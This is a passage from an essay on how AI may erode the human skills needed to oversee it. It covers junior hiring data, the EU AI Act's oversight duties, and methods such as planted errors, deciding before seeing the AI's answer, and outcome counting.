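People learn to supervise a kind of work partly by doing it as juniors, so a fall in junior hiring could leave fewer people able to check AI later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

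The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. (The 13 percent in the paper's well-known first version came from a different calculation.) More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data do.

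Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar decline in public data. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent relative to that of older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives falls of 15 to 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but not this time. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the recent decline to AI from their data.

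Job advertisements also give reason for doubt. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Iscenko and Millet showing that in highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Studies of companies that adopted AI have also had mixed results. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring, a Danish one that found no decline in early-career jobs, and one that found companies using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

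The sharpest fall in entry-level hiring may be in South Korea, where large companies used to recruit software engineers straight from university in yearly groups. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading technology companies have stopped doing this, and that entry-level posts made up only 4.4 percent of advertised IT jobs. According to the paper, it is hard to show that AI is the cause.

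If junior hiring fell by a fifth, a profession would have about a fifth fewer people to promote to supervisor in twenty-five years, when there might also be less work to supervise. The kind of work the remaining juniors do probably matters more. In an experiment reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker when the task was complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. If managers act on this preference, juniors will keep the hard cases and lose the easy ones their predecessors learned on.

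Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to others. A firm that spends three years teaching a junior to work without AI pays the whole cost, and a competitor can then hire her. The resulting shortage of skills would be slow to appear in the figures. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether the next generation is acquiring them.

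### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act depends on competent overseers being available. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their decisions, and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

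These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and lending, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The delay gives organisations time to prepare, but it also gives their staff longer to get used to approving whatever the AI proposes.

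Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot oversee algorithms in the ways these policies require. He compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. In his view, the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person then takes the blame for its failures. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that its proposed oversight works.

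The trial in Pakistan supports Green's view, since its doctors had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice. So does the finding that most American judges did worse than a risk score when they overruled it. But about a tenth of those judges did better than the score, so some people can oversee such tools well. Article 14 might achieve more if regulators asked organisations for evidence of how many AI errors their overseers catch. Neither article requires anyone to learn or practise the work without AI, so an organisation could comply in 2028 and still have nobody competent to appoint in 2050.

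### Ways to keep the ability to check

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious remedy, and The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, and their unaided results still seem to have got worse. If that result is right, alternating days may not be enough, and the Norwegian results suggest that longer breaks might work better. Patients may also get worse care on days without AI, which a hospital could avoid by having doctors practise on old cases with known outcomes.

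Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also gives them practice on real cases. A doctor who signs off on two hundred doses a day can't work them all out first, but the program could hide its answer for a random one in twenty, so she would work out about ten. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves skill over several years. Trattner has proposed a trial that would help to find out. One group would see the AI's verdict first, the other would have to judge the evidence first, and both would later be tested without the AI.

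Hospitals could also plant errors, as the mammography experiment did. Suppose a hospital adds 20 wrong doses to each doctor's work over a month and cancels any that the doctor approves. A doctor who notices 80 percent of such errors will catch about 16, and one who notices 40 percent will catch about 8. Luck usually wouldn't explain a difference that large. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Frequent planted errors may make people more alert, so the measured rate could overstate how many errors they would normally catch. Planting errors also measures skill without improving it, unless the hospital retrains the people who miss them. Sánchez recommends evaluating related measures, such as tests of unaided competence and records of how often doctors overrule the AI, but says they still need validation.

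The design of the AI matters for people still in training. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse without it. A tutoring version that guided students instead of simply solving the problems largely prevented this harm.

Exams without AI may help identify people who have learned the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. These are correlations, but they suggest that the contests select people who use AI to help them learn rather than to do the work for them. A medical school could let students use AI in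 coursework but require them to pass an exam without it.

Making a decision reversible is a weaker safeguard than it looks if nobody remembers how to make it. In the earlier calculation, a hospital with an 80 percent chance of noticing a bad dosing program early could hand over doses if the chance that the program was good exceeded 0.72. If deskilling cut the chance of noticing to 40 percent, the expected loss from a bad program would rise to

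0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.76

and the threshold to 5.76/6.76, or about 0.85. The hospital would then need to be surer of the program than it was at the start, just when its staff had become less able to judge it. Even if it noticed the problem, it would need doctors who could work out two hundred doses a day by hand.

### Skills that may safely lapse

Keeping every skill alive would be expensive, and some are no longer worth keeping. Hardly anyone can run a manual telephone exchange today, and nobody is worse off. People can give up a skill if they have another way to find out when the machine is wrong.

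Individual skill isn't always a good check on AI anyway. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The doctors using it still had their skills, but each saw only one patient at a time, and the problem emerged only when someone counted results across thousands of patients.

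Counting outcomes can also show that people need to do less. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI than without it. Radiologists in such a programme get less practice, but counting these cancers would reveal a serious decline in screening even if no radiologist could have spotted it.

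This kind of check works when errors show up in the results reasonably soon and people agree on what counts as an error. It works much less well for decisions like whether to expand a cancer ward or a maternity ward. It also can't replace the skills people need in an emergency, when the AI is unavailable and there is no time to relearn them. And somebody still has to establish the correct answers the AI is measured against. In breast screening that is usually a pathologist, who examines tissue under a microscope. If pathologists came to rely on AI that made the same mistakes as the screening AI, the count would no longer reveal them.
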